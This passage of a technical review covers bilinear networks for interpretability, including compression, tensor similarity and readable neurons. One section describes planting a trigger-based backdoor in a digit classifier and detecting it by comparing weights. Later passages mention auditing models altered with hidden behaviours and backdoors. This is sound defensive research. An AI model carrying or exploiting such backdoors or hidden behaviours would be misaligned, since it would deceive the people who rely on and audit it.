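For example, two networks might both compute x₁x₂, one with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and the other with w′ = (0, 1) and v′ = (1, 0). Their weights differ in every entry, but step 2 correctly treats the networks as identical. The first term is 0 and the second is 1, so the total is the same as when either network is compared with itself.

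### Compressing a whole network

Dooms and colleagues call their networks χ-nets, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable networks". They use calculations of this kind to find out which hidden directions matter to the network as a whole. This is hard to judge from one layer, because a direction with large incoming weights has little effect if the next layer multiplies it by nearly zero. Their method has three steps:

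1. **Orthogonalise.** Working up from the input, rewrite each layer so that its outputs are perpendicular and have a norm of one, and move the remainder into the next layer. The network still computes the same function.
2. **Diagonalise.** Working down from the output, calculate how much each hidden direction contributes to the coefficients of the whole network. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are a new set of directions, ranked by importance.
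3. **Truncate.** Remove the least important directions.

On the house-number network, Dooms and colleagues removed about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The table compares their method with a standard decomposition applied to each layer separately. The effective dimension counts directions, giving less weight to weaker ones.

| Position in the network | Effective dimension, layer by layer | Effective dimension, whole network |
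|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Before layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Before layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

A layer seems simple only when the calculation also includes the layers above and below it. This is the best evidence so far that studying a whole network exactly can reveal something that studying its layers separately misses.

This network was also easy to read because its first two layers are nearly linear. Dooms and colleagues took the main eigenvectors for each digit in the third layer and traced them back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were exactly linear. The strongest eigenvector usually looked like a typical example of the digit, and the next one like its most prominent stroke. For the digit 5, negative eigenvectors matched a stroke that would close the top and turn it into a 9. This is much like reading a single bilinear layer.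 The method remains untested on networks in which several layers of products all matter, and Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to read.

Even here, a few eigenvectors didn't always explain the network's output. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect supported 9. The network still classified the image as a 3, by a small margin, because many weak negative features together lowered the score for 9.

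Under the method's error bound, keeping the change in the whole tensor below 10% of its norm means that each cut in the three-layer network may discard at most 0.067% of the squared norm (0.1² divided by the 15 connections in the tree). The number of connections roughly doubles with each layer, reaching 8,191 for 12 layers, so the allowance becomes very small. The bound applies to the coefficients, not to the loss or accuracy, which Dooms and colleagues leave to future work.

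Width also limits the method, because running time grows with the fourth power of the number of hidden units and memory use with the third. A layer with 4,096 units would take about 65,000 times as long as one with 256, and its tensor would have 69 billion entries. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to run out first.

### The accuracy of χ-nets

The χ-net paper's results on house numbers show an accuracy gap between the networks and their baselines at every depth, although the abstract describes the two as having "equal accuracy".

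| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

According to the paper, a χ-net needs four layers to nearly match a ReLU network with two, and ReLU networks benefit from longer training while χ-nets sometimes do not. The gap could therefore widen with more passes through the same data.

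### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the inner product to measure whether two networks compute the same function. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' polynomials, which is their inner product divided by the product of their norms. It ranges from −1 to 1 and can be computed without data.

They prefer a version that matches how similar the outputs would be, on average, for random inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a single output without constants, and with interaction matrices Q and Q′, the average product of the two outputs is

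2 Σᵢⱼ QᵢⱼQ′ᵢⱼ + tr(Q)·tr(Q′),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For example, x₁² and x₂² share no coefficients, so their plain similarity is 0. Their outputs are both positive, however, and the second term raises the similarity to 1/3.

A score of 1 guarantees that one network's outputs are a fixed positive multiple of the other's for every input. Two classifiers with a score of 1 therefore choose the same class for every image, which testing on a finite set of images cannot establish.

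The converse also holds for a single layer, so two layers that compute the same function always score 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues state this for networks in general, but their appendix explains that in deep networks they account for swapped factors only within each layer, because doing so across layers would mean expanding the tree. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function, but the recursion above can give identical functions a score of 0. For example, one two-layer network might compute x₁x₂ and then square it, while another computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them. Both give x₁²x₂², but they score 0 because their first layers have no monomials in common.

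Two tensors can also differ in important ways when their score is high but below 1. If both are scaled to a norm of one, a score of 0.98 corresponds to a difference with a norm of 0.2. That difference could be concentrated on a rare kind of input.

### A planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on images of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The resulting classifier classified 96% of the marked images as 9. It still classified 81% of clean test images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

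They saved copies of the network before and after the change and measured how similar the copies were. The table shows the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the two groups, so a larger number means the groups are more clearly separated.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
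| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity separated the two groups better than any other measure that didn't require knowing the trigger, and it showed which digit was affected. But it needs a copy of the network from before the attack for comparison, and it doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like. The similarity for a digit can also change sharply without an attack. In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues added digits to the training data one at a time, later removed the 9s, and then put them back, and the similarity for the digit 9 changed sharply each time. The researchers acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than identifying which components cause them.

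Tensor similarity can also be affected by differences between networks that never change their answers. In one experiment, one-layer networks were trained to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine kinds of random input. For eight of these, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs on those inputs. For the ninth, the last number was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61. A network trained on this kind of input never has to choose the last position, so many of its weights don't affect the result but still count in the score. Real data probably contains many restrictions like this.

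The largest test used the attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters and two layers of bilinear attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared 101 copies saved while it trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. Tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions between them, while other measures distinguished only the earliest copies from the rest. The method is useful for following training, but unlike in the digits test, nobody knew the correct phases in advance. The model had no bilinear feed-forward layers, so the test doesn't show how the method performs on a full bilinear transformer.

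### From exact algebra to understanding

The case for using bilinear networks to make models understandable depends on four claims: the networks perform about as well as standard ones, their weights determine the function exactly, people can use algebra to answer questions about the whole function with a reasonable amount of computation, and people can understand the answers.

Most of the evidence that polynomial networks perform well comes from different networks than the evidence that they can be analyzed exactly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite experiments by Shazeer and by Pearce and colleagues to show that polynomial models are competitive, but those language models kept softmax attention and normalization. They are therefore not polynomials as a whole, and the calculations above don't apply to them from end to end. The fully polynomial image networks suit these methods better, although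 nobody appears to have applied the methods to one of them. No language model has yet combined competitive performance with exact algebra across all its layers.

Some properties of a network are also far easier to compute from its weights than others. Norms, angles and low-rank approximations are quick to calculate. Safety often depends on the worst case, such as whether any input can push an output above some threshold, and that can be much harder to determine. For one bilinear layer without constants, the largest output over all inputs of length one is the largest eigenvalue. Two layers give a polynomial of degree four, and finding its maximum is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

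The most doubtful claim is that people will understand the answers. The researcher who trained the 500-million-parameter models with bilinear attention supports the approach and had all the algebraic tools available, but reported in 2026 that interpreting such networks was still very hard. They could not yet interpret a bilinear transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, and were struggling even with simple algorithmic tasks.

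One reason is that a deep network can combine its inputs in so many ways. With residual connections, each layer passes on its input and adds products of pairs. If n different combinations reach a layer, n + n² leave it, counting ab and ba separately. Starting from one combination, there are 1,806 after four layers and a number with 834 digits after twelve. Most of these may contribute almost nothing, as in the house-number network. It is not known whether this is also true of language models, and the prospect of reading them from their weights depends heavily on the answer.

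### Readable neurons in ordinary models

The case for replacing activation functions also assumes that standard networks are hard to read, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons (hidden units in a feed-forward sublayer) describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. The usual view had been that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so people have to train sparse autoencoders to separate them.

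In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand another 2–4%. Neurons that look like mixtures have often spread to related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

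The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two critical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood.

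More systematic evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in its experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's activations token by token from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The paper also reports some individual neurons with unrelated functions.

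Neurons appear even more consistent when we look at what they add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model promotes the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, even though the inputs have little in common.

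Readable neurons don't necessarily make a whole model readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction may therefore require covering more neurons as models grow.

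These findings weaken the case for bilinear layers. However, a neuron's description is based on texts that activate the neuron, so it may miss a response to a trigger that those texts don't contain. Tensor similarity covers every possible input, but it only provides a comparison, and only for small polynomial networks.

Neurons can already help with the same problem in ordinary language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had deliberately altered, in some cases by adding backdoors. Like tensor similarity, the method needs an earlier version of the model, but it has no mathematical guarantee.

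It is also unclear whether bilinear neurons would be as readable. The Qwen and Llama models use SwiGLU, and without its gating function, two opposite kinds of input can activate the same pole of a neuron equally strongly. Bilinear neurons might therefore each have a larger number of unrelated roles, but none of these studies tested this.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Research on bilinear networks belongs to the older, more ambitious program.

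### Uses alongside standard networks

Bilinear networks could be useful as test beds for interpretability methods, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose, even if they never replace standard networks. A researcher can use algebra to check whether two parts of a bilinear network do the same thing, whereas in a standard network the check depends on the chosen inputs. A method that fails in this easier setting is unlikely to succeed on SwiGLU, which differs only by the Swish. Success would be less informative, because a method that relies on exact coefficients may not work on a network with an activation function or softmax.

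Another idea, so far only a proposal, is to build small bilinear models for single tasks where failures have serious consequences, such as driving or running an electric grid. Developers could accept lower performance in return for reliability they can check. This would require a method for understanding a model from its coefficients, which is still missing.

The most developed use of the algebra is on ordinary models. A bilinear autoencoder takes an internal vector x of a language model and reconstructs the products of all pairs of its entries, instead of the entries themselves. Each of the autoencoder's features is a quadratic function xᵀQx. A vector with 1,024 entries has over a million such products, but they don't have to be computed explicitly during training. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* explains that the reconstruction error depends only on the features' values,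 the inner products between features, and the length of x.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* tested three versions of the autoencoder on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. In the simplest, each feature is the square of one weighted sum. In the second, it combines a few squares from a shared set, and in the third it can be any quadratic. The more flexible versions had lower reconstruction errors in every layer tested. Most of the features built from a few squares needed no more than five dimensions, and some had a recognizable shape. In one, uses of the word "drug" lay between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Most of the unrestricted quadratic features spread over many dimensions, so the low-dimensional structure appeared only when the design required it.

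The paper also proves that quadratic features become exponentially more selective than linear ones as the number of dimensions grows, but the proof uses the same threshold for both. For unit vectors, the square of a weighted sum exceeds 0.5 only when the sum is above 0.71 or below −0.71. A linear feature with a threshold of 0.71 would be at least as selective, so the advantage comes from the choice of threshold.

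Because the features are polynomials, researchers can compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights. Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favored sparse features agreed on 15–50% of their individual features. When the sparsity settings were similar, the spaces spanned by their full sets of features agreed by more than 90%. Researchers can therefore use exact algebra to identify a stable space without knowing which directions in it are the real concepts. Nobody has yet removed or changed these features to test whether the language model uses them. The paper calls this test the most important next step.
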